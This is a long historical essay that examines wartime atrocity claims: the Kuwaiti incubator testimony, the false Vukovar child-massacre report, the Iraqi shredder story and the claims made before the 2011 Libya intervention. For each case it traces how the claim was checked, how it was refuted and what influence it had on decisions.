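Bush used the story more after the hearing. On 16 October he said that Iraqi soldiers had unplugged the oxygen to incubators holding 22 premature babies and shot the hospital employees. Counts of how often he told the story over the following months range from six to at least ten. Hurst, in *The Rhetorical Strategy of George H. W. Bush during the Persian Gulf Crisis*, counted 47 references to Iraqi abuses in Kuwait in the President's public statements from 2 August to mid-January, 28 of them between 18 October and 5 December. Bush referred to Iraqi aggression 113 times over the same period, so atrocities were not his main argument overall.

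Bush began to dwell on abuses in Kuwait only in mid-October, although he had known of them since early in the crisis and the Emir had spoken to him in September. Hurst attributes the change to worry about the polls. In September Bush wrote in his diary that he was worried about "eroded support", and in October his pollster, Robert Teeter, told him that he was giving too many reasons for his policy. Teeter recommended concentrating on Iraqi aggression and Iraq's American hostages. He did not recommend emphasizing the incubator story, so he and Kuwait's public relations firm seem to have reached different conclusions about what would move Americans.

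### What people could check while Kuwait was closed

Iraq refused to admit any independent body to Kuwait. On 4 October its deputy prime minister, Taha Yassin Ramadhan, threatened "to cut off the leg of any person" who entered without permission to investigate. American diplomats in Kuwait City could not leave their embassy compound. On 21 October Iraqi officials escorted a group of journalists to a maternity hospital, where doctors denied that soldiers had killed any babies. The denial was correct, but the doctors were speaking under Iraqi supervision, so people had little reason to trust it. When journalists reported seeing incubators in the hospitals, Kuwaiti officials answered that Iraq had brought them back for show.

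The story could have been partly checked before the liberation, although Hill and Knowlton later argued that nobody could have verified it. Exiled officials of Kuwait's health ministry said the whole country had about 200 incubators, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that 312 babies died after soldiers removed them from incubators at a single hospital. The *Los Angeles Times* column *Sifting for the Truth on Both Sides* (1991) made a similar comparison with one of the largest hospitals in Los Angeles, which had 13 incubators.

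From October, Middle East Watch interviewed dozens of doctors and other health workers who had stayed in Kuwait after the invasion and then escaped. Most categorically denied that such killings had occurred. Fawziyya al-Qattan, an obstetrician who had worked at the Maternity Hospital until mid-November, said in December that all its incubators were still there when she left. Staff from al-Addan rejected Nayirah's account soon after she gave it. Some of the exiles said groups linked to the Kuwaiti government had told them to keep quiet unless they would endorse the story.

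By late 1990, Middle East Watch privately thought the claims were "at best, highly exaggerated", but in December and January it said publicly only that it could not confirm them. Its director, Andrew Whitley, testified about Iraqi abuses to a House committee on 8 January 1991 and did not mention the babies. This caution was defensible, because nobody from the group had seen the hospitals. But members of Congress who were about to vote could not tell from Whitley's testimony that most of the group's witnesses contradicted the story.

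The easiest way to check Nayirah's story was to find out her surname, which did not require access to Kuwait. Anyone who learned it would have known to ask for proof that she had been at the hospital. The public did not learn her surname for fifteen months because the people who knew who she was kept it to themselves.

### From first doubts to refutation

The first detailed challenge in a major American newspaper seems to have been a *Los Angeles Times* column on 17 January 1991, five days after Congress voted and the day after the bombing began. The columnist called the story untrue but insisted there were thousands of real examples of Iraqi brutality. He reported that exiled Kuwaiti doctors disputed the story and that a Middle East Watch researcher, Aziz abu Hamad, had found no credible eyewitness. He also noted that Amnesty's report described newborn quadruplets in incubators at al-Razi,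 an orthopaedic hospital with no maternity ward or incubators. Almost all this evidence came from people outside Kuwait and was available before the vote.

Coalition forces liberated Kuwait at the end of February, and the story was refuted less than three weeks later. On 15 March ABC television broadcast interviews with Mohammed Matar, the director of Kuwait's primary health care system, and his wife, Fayeza Youssef, who had run the maternity hospital. Youssef said that soldiers had not taken babies out of incubators, and that babies had died because there were no nurses to care for them. Matar called the reports "just for propaganda". According to the Reuters account in the *Los Angeles Times*, *Doctors Reportedly Deny Iraqis Took Away Babies' Incubators*, ABC also found that the incubators had been in storage rooms, out of reach of Iraqi troops. Whitley's organisation told ABC the same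 day that it had found no evidence for the story.

Between 12 and 31 March, Middle East Watch visited every hospital named in the allegations. At the Maternity Hospital, its investigators accounted for all of the roughly 90 incubators, some of which staff had hidden in a partitioned-off office, and learned that only about a fifth had been in use in early August. At al-Addan they found about 25 incubators, the same number as before the invasion. The director, who had worked there from the invasion until December, denied that anybody had thrown babies out of them. These witnesses had no reason to protect the Iraqi army, since they loathed the occupation and some had secretly photographed victims of Iraqi torture.

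The investigators also found a likely explanation for the burials. On 24 August 1990 workers at al-Rigga cemetery buried thirty infants, more than in a normal month. The cemetery's records showed that nineteen of them had died between 27 June and 1 August, before the invasion. The other eleven had died at different hospitals during the first three weeks of August. Families had left the bodies in hospital morgues because they had fled or feared the Iraqi checkpoints. A volunteer who had heard the rumours and handled thirty infants' bodies in one day could honestly have concluded that soldiers had killed them.

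Amnesty withdrew its support for the story on 19 April 1991, after its own visit, and said that it "did not stand up". Boyle's *Amnesty reports torture, killings in Kuwait* notes that the visiting team also confirmed the overall accuracy of the December report. Debunking the story took a little over six months, counted from the health minister's claim of 5 September to the ABC broadcast of 15 March. The broadcast came two months after the vote for war, too late to affect the decision.

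### Nayirah's identity and the replies

Many Americans learned that the story was false only on 6 January 1992, when *The New York Times* published an article by John R. MacArthur, the publisher of *Harper's Magazine*. MacArthur revealed who Nayirah was. He also questioned the caucus chairmen's links with Hill and Knowlton, which rented office space at a reduced rate to a human rights foundation that the two men headed. The story had been refuted ten months earlier, but his article identified a motive for it and a conflict of interest.

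Lantos replied in interviews and in a letter to the newspaper. He said that being the ambassador's daughter made Nayirah more credible, and that her account matched those of other witnesses and of Amnesty. Amnesty had by then retracted its account. He also argued that even if her story were "fictitious from A to Z", that would not diminish the real violations. This is true, since Iraqi forces did torture and kill Kuwaitis, but it is a weak defence of a hearing meant to establish what had happened.

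Thomas Eidson, Hill and Knowlton's chief executive, wrote that the firm had never knowingly helped produce deceptive testimony and had had no reason to doubt Nayirah. He cited Bahbahani's evidence to the Security Council as corroboration, but Bahbahani had told ABC ten months earlier that he did not know where the babies had come from or whether they had been stillborn. The firm also referred investigators to al-Hammadi, the neurologist in the last row of the table. He had told Congress in August 1991 that the Iraqis took the Maternity Hospital's incubators to Iraq, but in January 1992 he said the Iraqis had never come for them. In May the firm sued a German television programme that had reported the affair. According to MERIP, the court refused to order a retraction.

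New witnesses also came forward. Stars and Stripes (1992) carried an Associated Press report in which a Kuwaiti medical student said he had seen an Iraqi pull seven infants from incubators at the maternity hospital. On 4 February the US ambassador to Kuwait, Edward Gnehm, cabled Washington that his staff were convinced babies had died this way. Gnehm had himself repeated the figure of 22 deaths to reporters in September 1990, so he was not a neutral judge. His cable included an account from al-Addan hospital in which four babies died after an Iraqi officer disconnected an oxygen tube. That account differs from Nayirah's, and the hospital's director denied any such deaths there. Middle East Watch published its findings two days after the cable and observed that nobody defending the story had yet named a dead baby or bereaved parent.

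The Kuwaiti government then hired an investigation firm, Kroll Associates, which conducted more than 250 interviews over nine weeks. Nayirah told Kroll that she had never volunteered at the hospital and had only stopped by for a few minutes. She said she had seen one baby outside an incubator, for "no more than a moment". Her account to Kroll is the best evidence that her testimony was fabricated, because she gave it herself, to a firm working for Kuwait. Kroll did not fully clear the Iraqis, and *The Washington Post* headlined its June 1992 story on the inquiry "Report faults Iraqis in babies' deaths".

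Nayirah's account was false, and hospital and cemetery records rule out killings on the scale that Kuwaiti officials described. A soldier somewhere could have disconnected a baby's oxygen, but that claim is unverified. Babies certainly died because the invasion drove away nurses and cut off supplies, and Iraq is responsible for those deaths. Iraq also took some incubators. *Iraq gives back stolen incubators to Kuwait* (1992), published in *The Independent* that September, reported that Iraq was returning them, and Reuters counted two. Middle East Watch had heard of only two missing incubators, and the head nurse who reported the theft was sure that both had been empty.

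Even so, according to the National Security Archive (2003), the US Army included the deaths of 120 infants removed from incubators as fact in a war crimes report of November 1992. The Army attributed 1,082 civilian deaths in Kuwait City to Iraqi crimes, so the discredited claim made up about a ninth of an otherwise serious count. Ten years later, supporters of another war with Iraq told a story about a shredder in which Saddam Hussein's men supposedly killed prisoners.

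### Whether three senators changed their votes

Congress voted on 12 January 1991 after three days of debate. The House authorised force by 250 to 183 and the Senate by 52 to 47, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' chronology for *Saturday, January 12, 1991*. The resolution would have failed in the Senate if three supporters had voted against it, and in the House if 34 had. The Senate vote is therefore the official decision that a false story is most likely to have changed.

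Later accounts say that six or seven senators cited the incubators in speeches supporting the war, and Middle East Watch says "several". On either count, more senators cited the story than the three who would have had to switch sides to defeat the resolution. These counts don't show that the story caused the war, as is often claimed, because a senator who had decided in November would still have had good reason to cite it in January. The majority leader promised to keep the Senate in session for as long as any senator wished to speak, according to the Congressional Record (1991), so members had ample time to list every argument. To show that the story decided the vote, someone would have to identify three undecided senators who would have voted no without it, and the published counts identify none.

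Middle East Watch wrote that several Labor senators in Australia "reportedly changed their minds" because of the incubator story and gave the Prime Minister, Bob Hawke, the majority he needed to join the coalition. This is a stronger report of changed votes than the American counts because it concerns people who supposedly switched sides, but it does not name them, and the war did not depend on Australia. There is also no evidence that Bahbahani changed a vote in the Security Council, although the resolution authorising force came only two days after his appearance.

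### What the polls show

The best evidence on American opinion comes from the political scientist John Mueller, who collected nearly 300 tables of polling from the crisis. Support for war hardly moved after 10 October, though it should have risen if the story had turned the public towards war. Allen, O'Loughlin and colleagues (1994), in *The Media and the Gulf War*, cite Mueller's figures for November, when 46 per cent of Americans wanted to continue economic sanctions against Iraq and 42 per cent wanted to start a war. In early January the figures were 43 and 45 per cent, a change too small to be statistically significant. Opinion shifted sharply only on 16 January, when the bombing began and support for war jumped by 16 or 24 points, depending on the wording of the question.

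Other polls are consistent with this. Six weeks after Nayirah's testimony, a CBS News/*New York Times* poll found that only 21 per cent of Americans thought the United States should initiate military action. According to a MERIP article on Gulf War polling, the only reason for war that appeared to convince the public in that poll was stopping Saddam Hussein from developing nuclear weapons. But Hurst finds that, across the wider set of polls, resisting aggression was just as popular a reason. Neither account singles out the incubator story.

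Polls can't fully settle the matter. On 8 November Bush announced that he was sending another 200,000 troops to the Gulf, which alarmed many people who had expected him to wait for sanctions to work. Laboratory experiments do find that reports of atrocities raise support for war, and the atrocity stories might have kept support from falling further. Hurst concedes that nobody can prove or disprove this, but he thinks it unlikely, because the reasons Bush added in the autumn were no more popular than the ones he had given in August.

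The troop announcement also helps date the decision to go to war. Bush had been telling the public that war was not inevitable. Mueller writes in *Public Opinion as a Constraint on U.S. Foreign Policy* (2000) that Bush was determined to go to war and kept this secret until after the congressional elections in early November. On this account, Bush had largely made up his mind about two months before Congress voted. The incubator story was already circulating by then, so the dates don't rule out that it influenced him. He later claimed that the abuses in Kuwait concerned him more as the crisis went on. But that claim comes from a memoir, and his public emphasis on atrocities followed his worries about the polls more closely than it did any new information.

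Bush was also prepared to fight without the Senate. He told reporters on 9 January that he did not think he needed a resolution from Congress, and he already had the Security Council's authorisation and a large army in the Gulf. While the result of the vote was still in doubt, some observers predicted that he would have to go to war without congressional backing, according to *1991 US Congress votes for war in Iraq* in the *Macau Daily Times*. According to a summary by the University of Rochester, where Mueller taught, he concluded that Bush led the country to war by convincing people that it was inevitable, rather than right or wise.

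An earlier refutation could therefore have mattered most in the first days of January, when the Senate was closely divided and Middle East Watch already had most of the testimony it needed. If the story had decided three senators' votes, exposing it would have defeated the resolution. Bush would then have had to choose between backing down and starting a war that the Senate had just refused to authorise. His own statements suggest he would have gone ahead, though perhaps later, and with much more opposition at home if the fighting had gone badly.

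## The false report of murdered children in Vukovar, 1991

Nobody refuted the incubator story for six months. In November 1991 the news agency Reuters withdrew a false report of murdered children in Vukovar after one day, but many Serbs continued to believe it.

Croatia declared independence from Yugoslavia on 25 June 1991 and was soon fighting the Yugoslav People's Army (JNA) and local Serb forces. Vukovar, a Croatian town on the Danube, had 45,000 inhabitants before the war, 43 per cent of them Croats and 38 per cent Serbs. Vreme's *Vukovarska apokalipsa* quotes a Croatian general who dates the main attack to 24 August. The Croatian forces in Vukovar surrendered on 18 November. About ten thousand people came out of the cellars into a ruined town. Vasic (1991), in *Vukowar*, compared the ruins with Warsaw in 1945.

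The story of the murdered children can't have started the war in Croatia, which was already months old by then. It could only have worsened that war or made Serbs readier for the next one, which began in Bosnia in April 1992.

There were real Serb victims in Vukovar, but the 41 children in the Reuters report were not among them. P-portal's *It is not true that there were no Serbian civilian victims* describes numerous killings and disappearances of Serb civilians there in 1991, for which no Croatian court has yet convicted anyone.

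### Four days in November

On Wednesday 20 November Reuters issued a story headlined "41 Children Found Dead in School after Croats Flee". Goran Mikić, a 22-year-old Serbian freelance photographer, had given the account to a Reuters correspondent, Vjekoslav Radović. Mikić placed the killings in Borovo Naselje, a suburb of Vukovar, and said the victims were Serbs between five and seven years old. Reuters told its subscribers that he had worked for the agency before and was "a reliable witness", according to *Reuters* (2010), a *Washington Examiner* opinion piece hostile to the agency.

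That evening the story led the news on Belgrade television, which spent hours on it. The fullest account of the coverage is de la Brosse's *Political Propaganda and the Plan to Create a "State for all Serbs"*, an expert report for prosecutors at the Hague tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The newsreader told viewers that Reuters and the British network ITV were carrying the story. Belgrade television had received it from an Italian agency through Tanjug, the Yugoslav state news agency. All these versions originated with one man. As with the corpse factory story, repetition looked like confirmation, and the foreign names also made that confirmation look independent.

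The station then put Mikić on air. He said he had crept to within about twenty metres and seen plastic bags full of small bodies with their throats cut. He couldn't easily have judged the ages and wounds of bodies in bags from that distance. He put the number at about forty "according to their count", meaning the soldiers' count. He had brought dozens of close-up photographs of dead adults but none of the children. When his interviewer asked why, he said a soldier had pointed a rifle at him and ordered him to lie down, and the interviewer accepted this. Two facts reported by De la Brosse should have stopped the story: the suburb's children had left during the siege, and no primary school in the combat zone had been open for a long time.

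The army denied the story on 21 November. Its denial is more credible than most because the army stood to gain from the claim and was already showing Vukovar to foreign reporters as proof of Croatian "fascism". Later that day, Reuters withdrew the story, apologised to subscribers, and reported Mikić's admission that he had not seen or counted any bodies. His admission does not establish whether he invented the story or passed off a soldiers' rumour as something he had witnessed.

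The denials came out while Belgrade television was showing a follow-up programme about the supposed massacre, and the presenter had to respond on air. He made a partial apology, saying that the young man had been very convincing, that nobody could now tell whether the story was authentic, and that people in a war "sometimes hallucinate". By then the only witness had retracted his account, so there was no longer any reason to treat the question as open.

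*Politika*, a Belgrade daily loyal to the Serbian president, Slobodan Milošević, went to print after both denials. Its front page of 22 November carried an article called "A Crime Committed Openly", which said that Croatian fascism had taken hundreds of lives and that journalists worldwide were reporting the murder of Serbs. The false report of 41 murdered children appeared on page two. The next day, the paper printed a short retraction at the back.

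| Outlet | The claim | The correction |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Story to subscribers worldwide, 20 November | Withdrawal and apology to the same subscribers, 21 November |
| Belgrade television | Lead item and hours of coverage, 20 November | A presenter's half-apology during a follow-up programme, 21 November |
| *Politika* | Page two, under a front-page article on Croatian crimes, 22 November | A few lines at the back, 23 November |

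### Who heard the correction

Four weeks later, *Truth Is Again a Casualty of War* (1991) in the *Los Angeles Times* wrongly reported that Serbian media had never retracted the story. Even a foreign correspondent writing about the fabrication had missed both corrections. The same article described people throughout the Serb-inhabited parts of Yugoslavia talking about the massacre as an established fact. Belgrade newspapers were still presenting it as typical Croatian savagery, and senior officials were citing it as evidence of genocide. No poll measured how many people believed the story, so these reports are the best evidence available.

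Reuters could send a correction to its subscribers, who were editors, but it could not make an editor in Belgrade pass it on to viewers. Cerovic (1991), in *In the Trap of Patriotism*, estimated that television formed about 90 per cent of Serbian public opinion. Milošević personally appointed the heads of the state broadcaster and the main newspapers, according to Borisav Jović, one of his closest collaborators. Jović summed up Milošević's attitude as "What is not published has not happened at all". The station's management took a similar view. De la Brosse records that one official, Vukar Jokanović, said state television had to take "a national position" and complained of people inside the media who were working against Serbia.

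Some Serbs read a proper debunking in *Vreme*, an independent Belgrade weekly, where Cerovic's column of 2 December treated the story as a skilful invention. He joked that Mikić had gone to Reuters because he knew that the domestic agencies were just as good at making things up, and noted that the domestic press was carrying on as if Reuters had denied nothing. In a short comment, *Vreme* said that if the children had existed, everything else about Vukovar would have been forgotten and its conquerors would have looked like liberators. It added that news of this kind leaves a trace even when it fails.

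The report was debunked within a day, which was fast for 1991, but the correction made little difference to the audience that mattered most. A fast retraction does little when the outlets that spread a claim also control who hears the correction. Readers abroad, by contrast, could learn the truth quickly, as they could when investigators exposed Russia's staged videos in 2022. Even so, experiments on retractions suggest that people who hear a correction may keep some of the original impression.

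The affair led to little accountability. Reuters dismissed the employee behind the story, but de la Brosse reports that he "purportedly" later became Tanjug's New York correspondent.

### The killings at Ovčara

When Reuters put out its story, Serb forces were holding prisoners from Vukovar's hospital whom they would shoot that night. Several accounts connect the story to the killings. In December 1991 unnamed Western diplomats told the *Los Angeles Times* that the photographer's tale had made Serb rebels so eager for revenge that they executed captured Croatian fighters the next day. The diplomats may not have meant the hospital prisoners, whose grave nobody found for almost a year.

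The tribunal later set out what happened in detail. The ICTY's *Summary of Judgement for Mile Mrkšić, Miroslav Radić and Veselin Šljivančanin* (2007) gives this sequence for 20 November:

- At about 10:00, buses left the hospital with more than 200 men and two women whom the JNA knew or believed to have been involved with the Croatian forces.
- At about 10:30 they reached the army barracks, where local Serb militiamen (the Territorial Defence) and paramilitaries surrounded the buses and threatened the prisoners.
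- Between 13:30 and 14:30 the buses arrived at a hangar at Ovčara, outside the town. Militiamen and paramilitaries beat the prisoners there for hours.
- Between 20:00 and 21:00 the command of Colonel Mile Mrkšić, who was in charge of all Serb forces in the area, ordered the military police guarding the hangar to withdraw.
- The militiamen and paramilitaries then took the prisoners away in small groups and shot them. They buried them in a mass grave that somebody had dug earlier that day.

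The tribunal found that Serb forces had murdered 194 identified people. It sentenced Mrkšić to 20 years for aiding and abetting murder, torture and cruel treatment, and the appeal judges upheld the sentence, according to SENSE, a news agency that covered the trials.

It is hard to blame the broadcast for the violence at Ovčara, because Belgrade television ran the story in the evening, after the beatings had gone on all afternoon and when the grave already existed. The men who did the beating had followed the buses to Ovčara and stayed there until late, so few of them can have been watching the news. The prisoners were also in danger before the story aired. On 19 November a senior JNA officer had warned international monitors that Serb irregulars or local people would attack any convoy that took Croatian fighters out. According to IWPR's *Yugoslav Army Insider Speaks of Vukovar Atrocities*,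 Bogdan Vujić, a military intelligence officer sent to collect prisoners, testified that he too had been warned that many would die.

There is no evidence that anyone passed the news to Mrkšić or to the men at the hangar, though the broadcast came shortly before the guards left and someone could have relayed it by radio or telephone. The judges said that only Mrkšić knew his full reasons. They singled out only one influence, the local Serb "government", which had met that morning and strongly opposed sending the prisoners to Serbia.

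There is a stronger case that rumour contributed to the violence than that the news report did. A survivor known as witness P told the tribunal in 1998 that local Serb fighters in the hangar had pointed at certain prisoners, "saying they had killed Serb children or been snipers", and that these men were beaten separately, according to the Croatian news agency Hina. His account shows that accusations of child murder were circulating among the killers, but he described accusations against particular men and did not mention a school or 41 bodies. Soldiers' talk of murdered children may have reached both the hangar and the photographer, in which case the rumour contributed to both the violence and the Reuters story, and neither of those caused the other.

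Similar stories circulated about the hospital itself. In a 1991 document, Amnesty International described a radio report that 15 children had been found dead in a nearby house "with numbered plates round their necks". The same broadcast accused two of the hospital's doctors, Vesna Bosanac and Juraj Njavro, of treating Serb patients like dogs. The Croatian authorities denied that Bosanac had discriminated against anyone.

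The ICTY transcript (1998) of hospital director Bosanac's testimony on 2 February that year does not support the claim, common in popular accounts, that she testified that somebody released the children story on purpose to provoke reprisals. She spoke about the shelling of the hospital, the failed evacuation and her own arrest, and neither side asked her about the children. She may have made the claim in her written statement to the court, which is under seal, or in a later trial. Even then it would be an inference, because she was in army custody when the story came out.

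De la Brosse lists several harmful effects of the story but does not include the Ovčara killings. He was writing for the prosecution in the case against Milošević. The prosecutors accused Milošević of using the media to further ethnic cleansing, so good evidence linking the story to the killings would have helped their case.

The idea that enraged local men acted on impulse also suited some of the accused. Šljivančanin, the JNA major who ran the hospital's evacuation, blamed vengeful militiamen, as did Vojislav Šešelj, a Serbian politician whose party had sent volunteers to Vukovar. When a judge put this theory to Bosanac, she replied that the volunteers, the militia and the army had "worked together", according to SENSE's *Judge Antonetti Tests Seselj's Theories*. If a false news story explained the massacre, the officers who left the prisoners unguarded would be less to blame.

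Debunking the report earlier could hardly have saved the prisoners. Reuters would have had to withdraw its story within hours, and the men at the hangar would have had to hear about the withdrawal and be swayed by it. Keeping the military police in place would have been far more likely to save them. Two days earlier, the JNA had held another group of Croatian prisoners overnight in the same hangar and moved them to Serbia the next morning without incident.

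The false stories may also have made the real massacre at Ovčara easier to ignore. Ljubiša Vukašinović, Šljivančanin's assistant, heard on 21 November that the prisoners were dead. He told the tribunal that he had also been hearing about roasted children and slaughtered babies, and "thought Ovcara was just another rumour of the same sort". Allied officials similarly remembered the corpse factory when they read reports of the Holocaust, but they had no part in the crime, while Vukašinović had escorted some of the prisoners to the hangar and had seen them "bloody, confused and afraid". His excuse therefore deserves some suspicion. IWPR's *Sljivancanin Aide Dismissed Ovcara Rumours* reports that the prosecutor suggested he ignored the rumours because he was complicit.

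### Volunteers, and the war in Bosnia

The story appeared as anti-war demonstrations in Belgrade were growing. De la Brosse writes that it undermined the opponents of the war and led to "a flood of fresh volunteers" for the front. His account is plausible, and it describes the most direct effect on escalation that anyone has attributed to the story. But he gives no enlistment figures, and the fall of Vukovar, which Belgrade presented as a liberation, could have drawn volunteers by itself.

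Other false reports came early enough to matter more to the outbreak of fighting in Croatia. Cerovic describes journalists who claimed to have seen around 20 dead Serbs in the Croatian town of Pakrac just before the trouble there started. The actual casualties were a few injured Croatian policemen. He thought the journalists must have known they were helping to bring on a war. Croatian media also incited violence. Government-controlled radio broadcast the whereabouts of Serbs with senior relatives in the JNA, which reportedly drove many officers' families from their homes.

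It is much harder to connect the false report of 41 murdered children with the decision to fight in Bosnia, which came months later and concerned who would control its territory. But Serb television used the same method again during the war there. During the siege of Sarajevo, the Bosnian Serb station TV Pale alleged that Muslims were feeding Serb children to the animals in the city zoo. Belgrade television repeated the claim on its 19:30 news, which had several million viewers, and cited a "Serb patrol" as its source. It had already apologised for one invented massacre of children, but again it did not check the story.

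## Unverified claims before the Iraq and Libya interventions, 2003 and 2011

Reuters withdrew its Vukovar report because the only witness admitted he had seen no bodies. In March 2003, supporters of war with Iraq also relied on a single witness, who said Saddam Hussein's regime had killed prisoners in a plastic shredder. Nobody has confirmed or refuted his account, so it counts as unverified, not fabricated. Before the Libyan war of 2011, governments acted on several claims that investigators later undermined. They also acted on a forecast of a massacre, which nobody can now test.

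### The shredder story in March 2003

The witness spoke to researchers from Indict, a British group that wanted an international tribunal to try Iraqi leaders. Ann Clwyd, the Labour MP who chaired it, had campaigned against Saddam's regime since the 1980s. The Independent reported that Tony Blair sacked her as a party spokeswoman in 1995 for missing votes while she was visiting the Kurds on the Iraqi border. Her independence from Blair's government made her a more persuasive advocate of the war.

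The journalist Brendan O'Neill (2004), in *Not a shred of evidence*, says the account was first told publicly on 12 March 2003, when Indict's head of research, James Mahon, described it at a meeting at the House of Commons. Clwyd's article, *See Men Shredded, Then Say You Don't Back War* (2003), appeared in *The Times* on 18 March, the day the House voted on the war. It quoted the witness as saying that he had seen 30 people die in the machine, some of them put in feet first, and that Saddam's son Qusay had once supervised the killings.

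The same article listed crimes for which there was far better evidence, including the gassing of about 5,000 people in Halabja and other villages in 1988, the genocidal Anfal campaign against the Kurds, and the crushing of the 1991 Kurdish uprising, which Clwyd said killed at least 30,000 civilians. O'Neill doubted the shredder story but accepted that Saddam had murdered many thousands of Iraqis, citing estimates from at least 17,000 (Amnesty International) to 290,000 (Human Rights Watch).

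The shredder story reached senior politicians within days. Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, wrote to Clwyd to praise her work and invited her to the Pentagon. On 25 March the State Department reissued her article for newspapers abroad to translate and reprint. John Howard, the Australian prime minister, told Australians on 20 March that *The Times* had "detailed the use of a human shredding machine" (Howard, 2003, *Address to the Nation*). He was explaining a decision his government had already taken, and he said his reason "above all others" was the danger of terrorists obtaining Iraqi weapons.

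Weapons were also the main argument in Britain. Blair's motion to the House concerned Iraq's weapons of mass destruction and its defiance of the United Nations. Hansard (2003) records him saying in the debate, "I have never put the justification for action as regime change." He described the regime's cruelty, including a man whose tongue had been cut out the week before, but did not mention the shredder. One Labour MP, Hugh Bayley, told the House that he had changed his mind and would now support military action because members of the Security Council had backed away from enforcing their own resolution.

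The vote was not close, because the Conservative opposition supported the government. An amendment stating that the case for war had not yet been established lost by 396 votes to 217, so 90 MPs would have had to switch sides to pass it. Blair told the House that 250,000 allied troops were already near Iraq. Six days of publicity for one witness are very unlikely to have decided the outcome.

The story may have had more effect on the public. Trevor Kavanagh, political editor of *The Sun*, later claimed that British opinion had swung behind Blair as voters learned about the shredder. The claim is hard to test because the article appeared only two days before the invasion, and the start of the war could itself have raised support. American support for war had jumped as soon as the bombing began in 1991.

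### The evidence a year later

O'Neill published his investigation on 21 February 2004, eleven months after the war began. No official body had held an inquiry into the story. Clwyd told him Indict's researchers had not checked the account against other statements or evidence, because "they were just taking witness statements". Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch told him they had no information about a shredder.

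He also interviewed a doctor who had worked at Abu Ghraib prison's hospital in late 1997 and early 1998 and had certified the deaths of executed prisoners. The doctor said prisoners were hanged, and perhaps occasionally shot, and that no colleague had ever mentioned a shredder. But a friend had once told him about one in a palace, and he thought the rumour might be true. The doctor's evidence is useful but covers only a few months at one prison. Clwyd had not said in her original article where the machine was, and placed it at Abu Ghraib only later.

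The other evidence for the story was weak. Kenneth Joseph, an American who claimed to have visited Iraq as a human shield, told a news agency on 21 March 2003 about people going feet first into a shredder "for plastic products". None of the human shield groups a journalist contacted had heard of him, and he could have taken those details from an article in *The Times* published three days earlier. In June 2003 Clwyd wrote about a prison record book that listed "mincing" as a method of execution. She told O'Neill that she had seen the book only briefly, that it was in Arabic, and that she did not know who had compiled it or where it was.

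Clwyd replied in *Shredder evidence*, a letter to *The Spectator* in April 2004, that the witness had named victims and executioners and given the place, month and year of the killings. She added that an officer at Abu Ghraib had told her, unprompted, that some detainees had confirmed the use of a shredder. O'Neill (2004), in *No hard evidence*, called this "yet more hearsay". That fairly describes the officer's remark, but investigators could have checked the witness's names and dates once coalition forces held the prison. Nobody has published such a check. In December 2005 a witness at Saddam's trial also said he had seen such a machine.

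Clwyd had listened to accounts of atrocities in Iraq for years, which helps explain why she believed the witness. She told the House in 2016 that an Iraqi contact used to bring her lists of people executed at Abu Ghraib, with accounts so dreadful that she asked him whether he was sure. According to Parallel Parliament's *Report of the Iraq Inquiry Debate* (2016), he would come back about a week later and say yes. His answer did not corroborate the accounts, because it came from the same person who had brought them.

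Clwyd or *The Times* could have done a basic check before the vote by telephoning the two human rights organisations between 12 and 18 March 2003. The Abu Ghraib doctor, who had left Iraq in 2002, may also have been reachable. These checks would probably have led to an article that called the account unconfirmed, which would have been more honest but would not have affected the government's case about weapons.

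### Libya from the first protests to the air strikes

Libyans in Benghazi began protesting against Muammar Gaddafi's rule on 15 February 2011. In the first days, security forces shot demonstrators and mourners at their funerals. Amnesty later estimated that 100 to 110 people had died in Benghazi and 59 to 64 in Baida, most of them probably protesters, according to The Independent's *Amnesty questions claim that Gaddafi ordered rape as weapon of war* (2011). Other claims about the regime spread alongside these real killings, some before the decision to use force.

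| Date in 2011 | Claims and checks | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February | News channels report aircraft firing on protesters; reports of foreign mercenaries spread the same week | – |
| 22 February | Gaddafi vows to hunt down his opponents house by house | – |
| 26 February | – | UN Resolution 1970: arms embargo, asset freezes and referral to the International Criminal Court |
| 1 March | The US Defense Secretary says he has no confirmation of air attacks on civilians | – |
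| 17 March | Gaddafi threatens Benghazi in a broadcast | UN Resolution 1973: no-fly zone and force to protect civilians |
| 19 March | – | First French air strikes |
| Late March | Rebels show journalists packets of Viagra | – |
| 8 June | The International Criminal Court's prosecutor alleges a policy of rape | – |
| Late June | Newspapers report Amnesty's findings | NATO's campaign is in its fourth month |

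Amnesty found no evidence that aircraft or heavy anti-aircraft guns had fired on crowds. The spent cartridges people picked up after shootings came from Kalashnikovs or weapons of similar calibre. The cartridges are good evidence about those shootings but weaker evidence about others. The analyst Alison Pargeter later told British MPs that Arab television channels had reported air strikes on people in Benghazi and that this "turned out not to be true".

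On 1 March 2011, sixteen days before Resolution 1973, the US Defense Secretary, Robert Gates, and the country's most senior officer, Admiral Mike Mullen, told reporters that they had seen no confirmation of the air attacks reported in February. A credible warning was therefore available well before the vote. But by mid-March the Libyan air force was bombing rebel-held towns, so a government could support a no-fly zone on 17 March without believing the earlier reports.

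The mercenary claim also appeared in two UN Security Council resolutions. Resolution 1970 required states to stop armed mercenaries from reaching Libya, and Resolution 1973 deplored the Libyan authorities' continuing use of them. Amnesty's investigators found no evidence for the claim. Donatella Rovera, who led their work in Libya, said that most of the men rebels had presented to journalists as mercenaries were undocumented migrant workers from sub-Saharan Africa. The rebels later released them quietly, so few people heard that the accusation was unfounded.

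Joffé, a British academic, told MPs in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015) that he thought the army had to rely "to some extent on mercenary forces", but that stories about African mercenaries had created a mythology of a threat to civilians. Libyans were ready to believe the stories because of tensions over African immigration, which had led to violent riots in 2000. The rumour led mobs to lynch or execute some migrants, and Rovera found two migrants' bodies in the Benghazi morgue.

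### The forecast of a massacre in Benghazi

The most important claim before the Libya intervention was a forecast that Gaddafi's forces would massacre civilians in Benghazi, a city of several hundred thousand people. By 17 March 2011 they were approaching the city, and Gaddafi announced on the radio that they would show no mercy. In the same broadcast he promised to spare those who laid down their weapons. Foreign governments believed they had a day or two to judge which statement he meant.

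Pargeter and Joffé told the committee that the fear of a massacre had been exaggerated. Pargeter pointed out that Gaddafi's forces had already retaken other eastern towns, including Ajdabiya, without a large-scale massacre. She said that his threats were aimed at armed Islamists, whom he called "the bearded ones", and that killing civilians would have alienated eastern tribes whose support he needed. Joffé added that perhaps only a third of the army was operational. Neither expected a peaceful reoccupation. Pargeter said that it "would have been bloody" and that Gaddafi would have shown the armed rebels no mercy.

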